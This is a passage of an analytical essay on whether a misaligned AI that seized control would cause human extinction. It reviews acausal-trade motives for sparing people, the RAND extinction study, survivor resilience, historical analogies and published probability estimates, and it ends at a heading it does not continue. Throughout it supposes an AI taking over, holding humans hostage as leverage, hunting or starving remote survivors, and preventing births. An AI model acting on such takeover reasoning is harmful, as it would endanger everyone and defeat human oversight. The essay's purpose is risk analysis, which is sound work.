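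In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters a lot to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he looked at it closely, but he didn't explain why. A participant in the later debate under Matolcsi's post gave a 15% chance that people would survive through something like ECL.

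The argument depends on which agents the AI resembles. An AI that has just seized power by force may have more in common with other AIs that did the same than with a careful civilisation that solved alignment. Its choice would then mostly be evidence about what those AIs choose, and it could cooperate with them without keeping any people alive. The argument requires only a tiny correlation between the AI's choice and the civilisation's, but nobody knows how to measure it. An AI that doesn't treat its own choices as evidence would ignore the argument.

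### Buyers with other plans

Outside parties could also reward an AI for harming people. Greenblatt mentions that the AI, or somebody rewarding it, could make threats. A civilisation that would give an AI resources to save humans might also give it resources not to torture them, so an AI that knew this would have a reason to keep hostages. This could be worse for people than being killed. Matolcsi tries to keep his own proposal from becoming a threat by promising even the AIs that fail his test a comfortable existence on a server. After commenters warned him about blackmail, he agreed that nobody should make firm commitments to acausal trade before understanding it better.

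Some aliens might want people for purposes of their own. Greenblatt gives the example of aliens who would spend a huge share of their wealth on performing rituals on the original civilisation. He notes that stored minds are easy to copy, so one buyer needn't outbid another to get them. This makes it easier for a kind buyer to rescue people, but a cruel buyer could also buy the same people.

Even someone who wants to reward an AI for sparing people might get less than they hoped for. Matolcsi would give an AI ten planets if it left everyone alone, but still two if it permanently left some human population alive in freedom, or if it killed everyone physically and ran copies of their minds. Suppose the larger reward is a ten-millionth of the universe and the smaller one is a fifth of that. Suppose also that sparing everyone delays the AI by a month, while running copies takes a trillionth of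 its resources. An AI that thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance it was being tested would then do best to spare everyone, but at 1 in 10,000 it would do best to kill everyone and run the copies.

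## How hard it is to kill the last survivors

Even for an AI that wanted everyone dead, the last million people could be harder to kill than the first several billion. Most people live close together and depend on shared supplies of food, water and power. The survivors would tend to be people who didn't, such as herders, islanders and crews at sea, along with anyone who had fled in time. They would be far apart and would know that something was killing people.

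The people who survived a first attack would be harder to kill with a second attack of the same kind. If a disaster killed half of the 80 million people who live most remotely and 99% of everyone else, about 119 million people would survive. A second such disaster would kill 83% of them, but a third would kill only 52% of those left, because by then nearly all of them would live somewhere remote. An AI trying to kill everyone quickly would have to find another method.

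Even a tiny fraction of humanity is a lot of people. If 99.99% of eight billion people died, 800,000 would be left, about the population of Bhutan. To leave fewer than 1,000, an AI would have to miss fewer than one person in eight million.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides an extinction into three stages, in which the damage starts, becomes global, and then reaches everyone. People can try to prevent the first stage and respond to the second. In the third, they depend on resilience, the ability of some people to survive a global catastrophe that nobody stopped.

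### The RAND study

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Their hypothesis, which one convincing scenario would refute, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone.

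RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, there would be too few to contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Some people would survive and could repopulate the world.

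They were less sure about disease, and couldn't determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction threat or rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves once they realised what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them with the disease or kill them in some other way.

The RAND researchers concluded that ordinary global warming wouldn't cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as calling this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the hypothesis, although the researchers found it unclear how an AI would help cause it.

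Only the nuclear case clearly supported the hypothesis, then. Vermeer's own summary is that killing everyone would be very hard but not completely out of the question. He and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
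- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The last item is on the list because the collapse of society wouldn't by itself kill everyone. The AI would then have to act against the survivors, with nobody left to run its power stations.

Two of these requirements become much easier to meet after a takeover. An AI that already ruled the world would control the physical systems, and it wouldn't need to persuade anyone or hide anything. The requirement of intent is more doubtful. Vermeer writes that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right, but heat from fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable as a by-product. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes unintentional killing, but it covers the deaths of "all or almost all" humans, so a scenario can be included without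 an explanation of how the last survivors die.

The RAND researchers also recognise that a capable adversary might combine methods. If three disasters each independently killed a random 99% of people, only 8,000 would survive all three. In practice the same remote people would probably escape more than once, so the number would be higher. Still, a combination of methods might kill everyone even if no single method could.

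### Why the killing might speed up instead

In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, John Clark Levin expects the opposite pattern. He argues that societies limit deaths until their defences fail, and that deaths then rise suddenly. A pandemic becomes far deadlier once the hospitals are full and the drug factories have shut, and a population may face massacre once the army protecting it loses. He therefore expects an AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, and gives only an 8% chance that a superintelligence would kill between 1% and 99% of people.

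He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the rest kill everyone on board. Very few kill around half the passengers, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would do that.

The comparison works well for people who depend on the same systems, since they are in something like the same plane, but not for everyone else. A family that grows its own food and has never seen a hospital doesn't lose much protection when the hospitals close. Levin's argument makes it easy to believe that deaths could go quickly from 10% to 90%, but it gives much less support for the step from 99% to 100%. His own worst category includes not only extinction but also futures in which the AI keeps a tiny fraction of people alive in zoo-like conditions.

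### The argument from unlimited time

Critics of the RAND study replied that it examined ways to kill everyone directly, but an AI could take control first and do the killing later. Taking control requires far fewer deaths. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly one for every 8,000 inhabitants of the Netherlands, and the country then surrendered. The critics argue that once an AI had permanent control, it could use any method and take as long as it needed, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors would delay extinction but not prevent it.

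Even a small yearly chance that an AI kills the last survivors leads to extinction eventually, as long as that chance stays above some fixed level. If the chance is 1% a year, the survivors have a 37% chance of lasting a century, a 5% chance of lasting 300 years and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand.

But the chance stays above zero only if the AI keeps both its control and a reason to continue. It might break down, lose a war with another AI or stop caring whether the survivors lived. If h is the yearly chance that it kills the last survivors and s is the yearly chance that it gives up or loses control for good, then, for small values of both,

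chance of eventual extinction ≈ h / (h + s)

The chance of extinction depends on how likely the AI is to find and kill the last survivors in a given period (h), and how likely it is to lose control or stop trying in that period (s). If h is 1%, the chance of extinction is about 91% when s is 0.1%, 50% when s is 1%, and 9% when s is 10%. Unlimited time therefore helps the AI only if it stays in control and keeps trying to kill the survivors for longer than they can stay hidden.

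A superintelligence might well keep control for a very long time, but its reason to keep killing is less certain to last. The last scattered survivors would pose little threat to it and use almost none of its resources, so an AI that had killed people to remove a threat or to free up resources might see no point in looking for them.

An AI might not have to find the last survivors to kill them. Some participants in a forecasting tournament thought that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult, and that an AI might ignore remote groups because they posed no threat. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies that the side effects of the AI's growth would reach those groups anyway. A nuclear explosion has a limited radius and immune systems can resist a pandemic, but an expanding industry could keep growing until it had changed the whole planet.

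This is a better argument than the one about patience because it doesn't depend on an AI staying hostile to a few thousand shepherds for centuries. But it holds only if the AI stays on Earth, keeps expanding here, and doesn't care enough about people to shelter them. An AI that moved its industry into space early, or broke down before that industry had grown much, might leave survivors in places it never reached.

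Forecasters who agreed about everything else could still give different answers if they considered different lengths of time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that avoiding extinction for a fixed period is different from avoiding it altogether. At a constant yearly chance of 0.1%, extinction would be 26% likely within 300 years, the period Greenblatt uses in his notes for Redwood Research, and 95% likely within 3,000.

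### How few people could continue the species

If the AI did stop, the survivors would still have to feed themselves and have children. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied civilisational collapse for the Forethought Foundation in 2020, puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, mention as few as 300. Vermeer gives a few thousand. The differences between these figures hardly matter to an AI trying to cause extinction, since it would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to get below any of them.

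The main biological danger for a small group is inbreeding. In a simple model, the share of its genetic variety that a population keeps after t generations is

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

where N is the number of people who have children. After ten generations, or about 250 years, a population with 10 parents in each generation keeps 60% of its variety, one with 100 keeps 95% and one with 1,000 keeps 99.5%. A population that shrinks briefly and then grows again therefore loses little. One that stays tiny loses a lot, and harmful inherited conditions become more common.

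There is some evidence that people can recover from a narrow population bottleneck. Rodriguez notes that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their numbers still grew rapidly, which is good evidence that genetic problems need not prevent a recovery. It is much weaker evidence that 350 people could manage alone, because they could buy food and tools from their neighbours.

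More recent evidence makes it unlikely that humanity came close to extinction when the Toba supervolcano erupted 74,000 years ago, as researchers once thought. We therefore can't learn much from Toba about how well a few thousand people would cope.

Rodriguez says that falling below the minimum viable population raises the risk of extinction but doesn't make it inevitable. A band of twenty people, for example, might live for decades and then meet another band. Full recovery would be slow. If a thousand people survived and their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would take about 1,600 years to return to eight billion.

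### Whether collapse would kill the rest

Rodriguez asked how likely various catastrophes were to lead fairly directly to extinction, within about a generation. She left aside the possibility of a second catastrophe later. Her judgements were as follows.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Chance that the rest die out |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, little other damage | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
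| 90%, with damaged infrastructure and a severe change in climate | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99%, with similar damage | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Below 50% |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Above 50% |

She expects the survivors to live at first on stored food and other supplies the dead left behind. These might last for years, which would give people time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Many would already know how, since there are between one and two billion subsistence farmers. But that knowledge has to suit the place. The men of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic with good equipment, starved and fell ill where the Inuit lived well.

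Survivors would also have to find one another. If 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rodriguez thinks they would find each other more easily than by random search, because people would gather at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, light fires on high ground and repair radios.

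Much of her optimism comes from the number of separate groups. If each of n groups has a chance p of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is pⁿ. With 800 groups of 1,000 people and a 99% chance that any one group dies out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 people and the same 99% chance for each, it rises to 45%, though she thinks 99% is much too pessimistic for groups that large.

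Commenters on Rodriguez's post disagreed with her in opposite directions. One thought that the death of half the population wouldn't cause a collapse, because the survivors could keep the best farms and power stations running and would have twice as much of everything per person. Another replied that workers would stay at home during a pandemic that deadly, and that fear of infection might stop people from cooperating in groups of more than about a hundred.

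A third commenter worried that after a partial recovery, people might regain powerful weapons before they had rebuilt governments and treaties, and might want revenge for billions of deaths. The RAND researchers similarly worry that a viable population could survive the first catastrophe but be far more vulnerable to the next one.

Natural hazards seem unlikely to kill the last survivors. The long survival of the genus *Homo* suggests that such hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing human extinction in any year. At that rate, the risk over a 1,600-year recovery would be about 0.2%. The actual risk would be higher, because our ancestors were more numerous than the survivors might be and already knew how to live off the land. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord also doubts that a nuclear winter would kill everyone, partly because New Zealand would probably escape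 the worst of it.

### Survivors with an enemy

These estimates depend on survivors facing separate problems in separate places. A drought in Kenya doesn't affect Chile, and it doesn't follow people who leave. An AI that was still hunting people would be a single danger to all of them, so their fates would no longer be independent. If c is the chance that it finds and kills every group, the calculation becomes

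chance of extinction = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Rodriguez's 800 groups had a 1 in 3,000 chance of all dying out. If c, the chance that a single cause kills every group, is 30%, the chance of extinction is also about 30%, and doubling the number of groups makes almost no difference. She warns that her estimate is too low if the groups' fates are linked, but she discusses links such as a shared climate and shared trauma, which are much weaker than a shared enemy.

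Fires and radio signals that helped survivors find one another would also help the AI find them. The rivers, roads and cities where people would naturally meet are obvious places for it to watch. Survivors might therefore have to choose between hiding in groups too small to last and risking discovery to join others. A group with only 20 parents in each generation would lose more than a fifth of its genetic variety in 250 years, so an AI that kept people too frightened to meet could eventually cause extinction without finding them all.

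Evidence from war has a similar limitation. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical distributions to the share of humanity that conflicts have killed each year, then extends them to 100%. When the fit relies on the deadliest years, which the analysis treats as the best guide, the yearly chance of extinction is astronomically low. The result depends heavily on the choice of distribution. More importantly, people fought all those wars, and nearly all of them wanted some people to survive. Fatigue, lack of money and the need to return home for the harvest also limited the fighting.

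Another commenter on Rodriguez's post thought that most of the extinction risk from war lay in a future conflict with far larger arsenals and billions of robots that hunted survivors, even in bunkers. An AI with such an army would have solved the RAND researchers' problem of how to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

### Which AIs the difficulty would stop

If people destroyed the AI or it broke down, Rodriguez's estimates would apply fairly well. Extinction would be unlikely unless the AI had already killed all but a few tens of thousands of people, or had left behind something that kept killing people, such as a pathogen or a ruined climate.

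A damaged AI that was still running would find it hard to kill the remaining survivors. If it had 1,000 working machines, it would have one for every 149,000 square kilometres of land, an area larger than Greece. It would need those machines to repair its power supply, and might lose any it sent after survivors. It could easily decide to leave people alone until it was stronger, and by then it might no longer have a reason to kill them.

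If an AI in control had no particular wish to kill the survivors, even a small difficulty could be enough to keep it from pursuing them. Sending a machine to search a mountain valley uses some energy, and the AI wouldn't do it if it gained nothing from killing the people there. Living somewhere remote would protect them from being hunted, but the effects of the AI's industry could still reach them.

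A superintelligence in full control that wanted everyone dead would have little trouble killing the last survivors. Thirty million robots would put one on every five square kilometres of land, and an AI that could build that many could later build many more. It could also think of methods that nobody at RAND had considered. People in submarines or deep bunkers might hold out for some years, but the AI could wait until they ran out of food or spare parts.

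## What human conquests and extinctions suggest

No AI has taken over the world, so nobody has seen how one would treat the survivors. But people have often gained overwhelming power over animals, diseases and other people, and we have records of what they did next. These precedents deserve limited weight because an AI could differ from people in important ways. They are mainly useful as examples of particular mechanisms.

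### Species that people wiped out

The spread of humans around the world shows how a newly powerful species can kill off others as a by-product. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) counts 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed a tonne or more, of which 11 survived to AD 1000. Far fewer small species died out. The paper concludes that people were the main cause and that climate mattered little.

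Hunters could drive large animals extinct without meaning to, because these animals breed slowly. Suppose a population can grow by at most 4% a year and hunters kill 5%. It then shrinks by about 1% a year, and at that rate 10,000 animals would fall to a single animal after about 920 years. People breed slowly too, though unlike mammoths they live almost everywhere.

The losses were much smaller where animals had long lived alongside humans. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* reports that sub-Saharan Africa lost at most 13% of its large mammal species, while losses were exceptionally high in Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first humans to arrive. This might mean that a gradual rise of AI would be safer than a sudden one, although African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt and people might have only a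 few.

Many of the large species that survived still suffered something like a partial catastrophe. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used DNA to reconstruct the history of 139 living species and found that 91% had declined. It estimates that the total number of large animals fell by 92–95% over 50,000 years. *Circling the drain* reports that wildlife now makes up only 1% of vertebrates by weight, compared with 76% for domesticated animals and 23% for people. These figures exclude birds, seals and amphibians.

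Most species have survived so far. *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* (Wiens and Saban, 2025) reports 989 extinctions since 1500 in a database of 163,022 species, or about 0.6%. The true number is higher because many island birds vanished before anyone described them (Scimex, *We've probably wiped out 1,500 bird species in the last 100,000 years*). Discover reports that 49,505 of the 175,909 species assessed by 2026, or about 28%, face extinction.

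Researchers disagree about what caused the recent losses. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes a study by Saban and Wiens, which found that most of the extinct species lived on islands, where the usual cause of extinction was invasive species that people had brought, such as rats and goats. Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, attribute 66% of 981 extinctions to factors other than invasive species, and note that the cause is known for only about a quarter of extinctions.

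On either account, most of these species died out as a by-product of hunting, farming, logging or trade. People released the rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands to control another snail, and in less than ten years it wiped out 51 native species that nobody had meant to harm. The thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, is one exception. Tasmania's government paid bounties on more than 2,000 of them between 1888 and 1909 because farmers thought they killed sheep.

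### If industry grew a thousandfold

The survival of most species is less reassuring if an AI's industry would be far larger than ours. If extinctions rose in proportion to industry, a thousandfold increase would raise the recorded extinction rate to about 1.2% of species a year, and half of all species would be gone within about 57 years.

Extinctions haven't risen in proportion to economic growth so far. The world economy has grown more than tenfold in the past century, while Saban and Wiens report that extinction rates among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates have fallen. Wiens gives conservation work as one reason. Svenning and colleagues report that the number of wolves in Europe has grown by more than 1,800% since the 1960s, which they attribute to greater tolerance of them. People in rich countries have been willing to give up a little for animals they once nearly exterminated.

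But industry could eventually take nearly all the land. Ecologists often estimate the effect with a simple rule:

share of species lost = 1 − (share of habitat left)^0.25

Under this rule, taking half of a habitat eventually drives 16% of its species extinct, and taking 99.9% drives 82% extinct. A thousandfold rise in energy use could also warm the planet by about 11°C through waste heat alone. The low losses since 1500 occurred while people left much of the land to other species and hardly warmed the planet with waste heat, so they are weak evidence of what such an industry would do.

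### The last cases of smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the clearest example of people setting out to eliminate something completely. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's official history, eradication took more than 175 years from Edward Jenner's discovery of a vaccine. Industrialised countries had got rid of the disease by the 1950s, but in 1967 it still infected 10–15 million people elsewhere. The WHO then began a special programme, and the last natural outbreak came in October 1977.

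The final stage was the hardest. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the history, describes large gains made with few resources up to 1970, after which the remaining countries needed "more heroic measures". One difficulty was that nobody knew where all the cases were. Ethiopia reported 722 cases in 1970, and the next year fewer than 80 staff found 26,329. In 1973, Indian health workers searched village by village and found almost five times as many cases in three months as in the same period a year earlier.

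Smallpox also returned to places that had eliminated it. Bangladesh had been free of the disease for more than a year when refugees brought it back in 1972, and by 1975 the country had 12,000 people working full-time to eliminate it again. At the start of 1976 the only known cases in the world were in 66 Ethiopian villages, but the virus spread to Somalia and lasted almost two more years.

This supports the view that killing the last survivors would take a separate, planned effort, but it doesn't suggest that an AI would lack the resources. The Center for Global Development puts the campaign's budget at $23 million a year. Rich countries could have paid that decades earlier, but they had protected themselves and given other countries a low priority. An AI that was indifferent to a few remote survivors might similarly give killing them a low priority.

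People would be harder to eliminate than smallpox in some ways, because they can plan an escape, while the virus had no animal hosts and caused an unmistakable rash. They would be easier to eliminate in other ways, because one survivor couldn't restart the species, whereas one infected person could start a new epidemic. Even after eradicating smallpox, governments kept samples of the virus in two laboratories for research, and an AI might similarly keep human DNA.

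### Conquest

The conquest of the Americas killed people both deliberately and as a by-product. Archaeology's *Colonization of the Americas May Have Cooled Global Climate* (2019) cites an estimate that disease, war and social upheaval cut the population from about 60 million to five or six million within a century of European contact. A 2019 PRI article by the researchers who made the estimate puts the deaths at 56 million, about a tenth of everyone then alive.

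Some Indigenous people survived, for several reasons. The epidemics didn't kill everyone, and survivors were often immune afterwards. The conquerors couldn't reach or control much of the interior. They also wanted workers. The Spanish crown granted colonists the right to demand labour and tribute from Indigenous communities, and the colonial government drafted thousands of men a year for the silver mines at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. This forced labour killed many people, but the need for workers also gave the conquerors a reason not to kill everyone.

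That protection was weak wherever the conquerors could find other workers. In the Caribbean, they brought in enslaved Africans as the Indigenous population collapsed. In Newfoundland, European settlers wanted the coast and had little use for the labour of the Indigenous Beothuk. Cut off from the sea, the Beothuk died of hunger, disease and violence, and the last known Beothuk died in 1829. An AI with capable robots would be more like the Newfoundland settlers than the mine owners of Potosí, because it would have little need for human labour.

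Moral and legal limits helped a little. After the priest Bartolomé de las Casas and others campaigned against the colonists' cruelty, Spain banned the enslavement of Indigenous people in 1542. Colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the new laws, and the crown withdrew some of them. The people who wanted restraint mostly lived in Spain and gained little from forced labour. After an AI takeover, there might be no distant authority to impose limits, unless other AIs or outside parties did so.

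### Coups

A coup is in some ways a closer match for an AI takeover, because the plotters seize control of a state from inside and want it to keep working. Many coups kill almost nobody. In Portugal in 1974, army officers overthrew a dictatorship in a day, and the only deaths were four people shot by the secret police. Plotters need officials to do their jobs, taxpayers to keep paying and soldiers to obey. Soldiers may also refuse to fire on their neighbours.

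An AI with its own factories and a robot army might need none of these people, so the comparison works best for a transitional period in which the AI still wants human allies. It also applies better to the seizure of power than to what follows. The Indonesian army and its allies still needed a population to govern, but they killed at least half a million people in 1965–66 while consolidating power.

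### Horses after the motor car

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost their economic value. The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had taken over their work.

That is a fall of almost 90%, but only about 5% a year. Owners sent many horses to slaughter, but the population could have shrunk nearly as fast if they had stopped breeding most of them, since few horses live beyond 30. An AI could also reduce the human population without killing anybody, by preventing most births.

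The number of horses then recovered to more than 6 million, because people like them and enjoy riding. This slight care saved the horse after it had lost most of its usefulness. But people decide which horses to breed based on their own preferences. Svenning and colleagues note that the Indian aurochs, a wild ox, survived only as domesticated cattle. If an AI likewise kept only a domesticated form of humans, that would be close to the substitution that Soares fears.

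### How much depends on the comparison

Forecasters often start from how frequently an outcome occurred in a set of similar past events, called a reference class. Freitas-Groff applied this method to superhuman AI in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the reference class and how he combined the estimates. These figures include the possibility that AI never takes over, so they should be lower than the chance of extinction after a takeover.

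The results vary widely even among classes based on the arrival of a new species.

| Comparison for the arrival of AI | Chance that a given species dies out |
|---|---|
| Humans, for large animals | 50% |
| An average great ape species, for large animals | 6% |
| An average primate species, for large animals | 0.1% |
| A predatory mammal brought to an island, for birds | 0.6% |
| A plant-eating mammal brought to an island, for birds | 0% |

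The first three rows rest on the same extinctions. Freitas-Groff divides the human figure by eight for the great apes and by 450 for the primates, because as far as he knows the other species caused no extinctions. This is reasonable for someone who doesn't know whether AI will be as powerful as humans or as harmless as orangutans. But an AI that has taken over the world is clearly more like humans in this respect, so the first row is the better guide. That row's figure depends on which animals count as large, and for the heaviest plant-eaters, Svenning and colleagues' figures imply 81%.

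Counting inventions gives a different range. Humanity has survived every dangerous invention so far, and with a standard starting assumption the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1)

where n is the number of dangerous inventions so far. If n is 7, the chance is about 6%, and if n is 81, it is about 0.6%. Someone has to decide which inventions belong on the list.

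Critics call this sort of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with a reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, and people can at least see which ones a high or low estimate depends on. He finds that the more someone relies on what humans did to animals, the more worried they should be. That seems right, but the argument is then about whether an AI would treat people as humans treated mammoths, rather than about the numbers.

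### How an AI would differ from people

Conquerors and their victims shared many values. Las Casas could appeal to a religion that the colonists claimed to follow, and Portuguese soldiers had families in the crowds. An AI might have picked up some human values in training, but the survivors couldn't count on that, so the human record is too reassuring a guide to how an AI would treat them.

People also depend on ecosystems. If they killed every insect, many of their crops would fail, so self-interest gives them some reason to stop. An AI that ran on solar panels wouldn't need pollinators or fertile soil. But it also wouldn't need to eat, and hunting and farming caused many of the extinctions.

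Limited technology has protected some populations and doomed others. People have tried to exterminate rats for centuries and failed, whereas a superintelligence might succeed. But the Spanish couldn't have stopped smallpox in Mexico even if they had wanted to, and ancient hunters had no way to know that they were killing the last mammoths. A superintelligence could count the survivors and shelter them with a tiny fraction of its resources, so it would be much less likely to kill everyone through ignorance or inability.

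## What estimates and forecasts say

Historical comparisons don't narrow down the chance of extinction after an AI takeover, so the published estimates depend mostly on people's judgements about AI. Greenblatt explains his estimate of 25% in the most detail. In notes for Redwood Research that he calls "pretty low-effort", he also expects about half of all living people to die if misaligned AIs take over. He defines extinction as everyone dying within 300 years, and counts people who agreed to become software as survivors.

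### How Greenblatt gets to 25%

He considers three ways in which everyone might die, beginning with industrial expansion. He combines his 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to spare people, its own or from outsiders, with his 20% chance that such a motive isn't enough. The chance that it exists and is enough is therefore

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. Two further considerations make him slightly more optimistic. He guesses there is a 30% chance that the AI would care about people much more strongly, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources, and some AIs might not want fast industrial growth at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

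The second possibility is an active wish to kill people or change them beyond recognition, which he gives a 4% chance of causing extinction. The third is that everyone dies in the takeover itself, which he puts at 5% if industry hasn't already caused extinction. The total is

15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

or about 25%. Simple addition slightly overstates the risk, because people can go extinct only once. If the three dangers were independent, the total would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or 22.5%, but that correction is tiny compared with the uncertainty about each input.

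For expected deaths, he adds the 25% chance that everyone dies to the deaths in the other 75% of cases, where he thinks about 35% of people would die on average:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

On these figures, a person alive at the time of the takeover has a roughly 50% chance of surviving it, while humanity as a species has a 75% chance. About half of the expected deaths occur in futures where other people survive.

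Greenblatt doesn't explain why industry would kill everyone in 15% of cases and only a large share of people in another 10%. But 15% is also the chance, on his figures, that the AI has no motive at all to keep people alive, and he thinks industry would kill everyone in that case. A motive that is too weak might still save a few people in shelters, which could account for the other 10%. This reading of his numbers is reasonable and makes them easy to vary.

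### How much depends on one input

Let m be the chance that the AI has some motive to keep people alive. If the AI always leaves some survivors when it has such a motive, and Greenblatt's figures for the other two dangers stay the same, then

chance of extinction = 1 − m × 0.96 × 0.95

The middle column of the table uses this formula. The last column uses the more pessimistic assumption that everyone dies in the 20% of cases where the motive isn't enough.

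| Chance of some motive to spare people (m) | Extinction if a weak motive saves a few | Extinction if a motive that isn't enough saves nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 31% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 38% |
| 50% | 54% | 64% |
| 15% | 86% | 89% |
| 10% | 91% | 93% |

The last two rows reflect the view of a reader who commented on the notes and put the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to spare people at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave only 1% to preferences the AI picked up in training, arguing that developers who had made an AI care about people in a lasting way would probably also have prevented the takeover. Changing only the chance that the AI has a reason to spare people raises the chance of extinction from about a quarter to about nine in ten.

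Another commenter on the Redwood Research notes instead gave upper limits of 50% for the chance that trade would save people from something like death and 25% for the chance that the AI's own niceness would. The commenter's own estimates were much lower. If trade and niceness were independent, even the upper limits would give an m of about 63% and a 43% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic during the discussion. He gave a chance of about 35% that the AI's own values would be enough, and about 75% that trade would be enough, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers it more for some other outcome. If these were independent, m would be 84%, almost exactly where he started. But he accepts that they are correlated, since if kindness comes naturally, both AIs and their trading partners would be kinder, and the conditions on trade lower the 75%. An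 m of 70% would give a 36% chance of extinction. His own estimate stayed at about 25%, although he raised the chance that industry would kill most people to 35%. He said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction caused much of the change.

The total also depends on the 5% estimate for the takeover itself. Raising that to 30% would bring the total to 43%, with no change in how kind the AI is. One commenter thought that killing people to make the takeover easier was by far the most plausible route to total or near-total extinction. Greenblatt thinks most takeovers would be less deadly than this, partly because human coups usually kill few people. He guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

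### Other estimates given a takeover

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths. This matches a fuller set of guesses he gave in 2023, which included a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. Dividing the second by the first also gives 50%, and the division is valid because both numbers are one person's beliefs and the second event is part of the first. His chance of extinction given a takeover must be lower, because "most humans" means more than half and so includes outcomes where some people survive.

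Levin gives a 29% chance to his worst category, extinction or a few survivors in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance to a superintelligence that kills between 1% and 99% of people. That leaves 63% for one that kills fewer than 1%. These figures are not conditional on a takeover. He says they imply that about 89% of people would die if a takeover happened.

He doesn't show how he gets 89%, but it follows if takeovers are exactly the futures in which more than 1% of people are killed. The first two groups, at 29% and 8%, then give takeover a 37% chance. If nearly everyone dies in the first group and half of humanity dies in the second, the expected share of humanity killed in a takeover is 33/37, or 89%. The first group, his worst outcome, would have a 78% chance given a takeover (29/37).

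That calculation leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 10 of Levin's 63 points came from such takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 70% and the chance of his worst outcome to 62%. Levin and Greenblatt may therefore disagree partly because they count different events as takeovers.

| Source | Deaths given a takeover | Extinction given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |
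| Christiano | 50% chance that most people die | No figure |
| Levin | About 89% of people on average | 78%, including survivors in "zoos" |

The commenter whose 2023 guesses implied a 33% chance of extinction given a takeover later changed one of those guesses. They lowered their estimate of the chance that more than 99% of people die from 50% to about 20%. If their other guess stayed the same, the implied chance of extinction given a takeover would fall to about 13%.

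Yudkowsky and Soares don't provide a comparable breakdown, but their view amounts to setting m close to zero, which makes extinction nearly certain almost regardless of the other inputs. In the comments on his post, however, Soares says he isn't arguing with high confidence that people get no future at all. He says they might live on in an alien zoo, or on an asteroid that the AI has turned into a computer. He seems surer that people would lose the universe than that none would survive in any form.

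### The 2022 forecasting tournament

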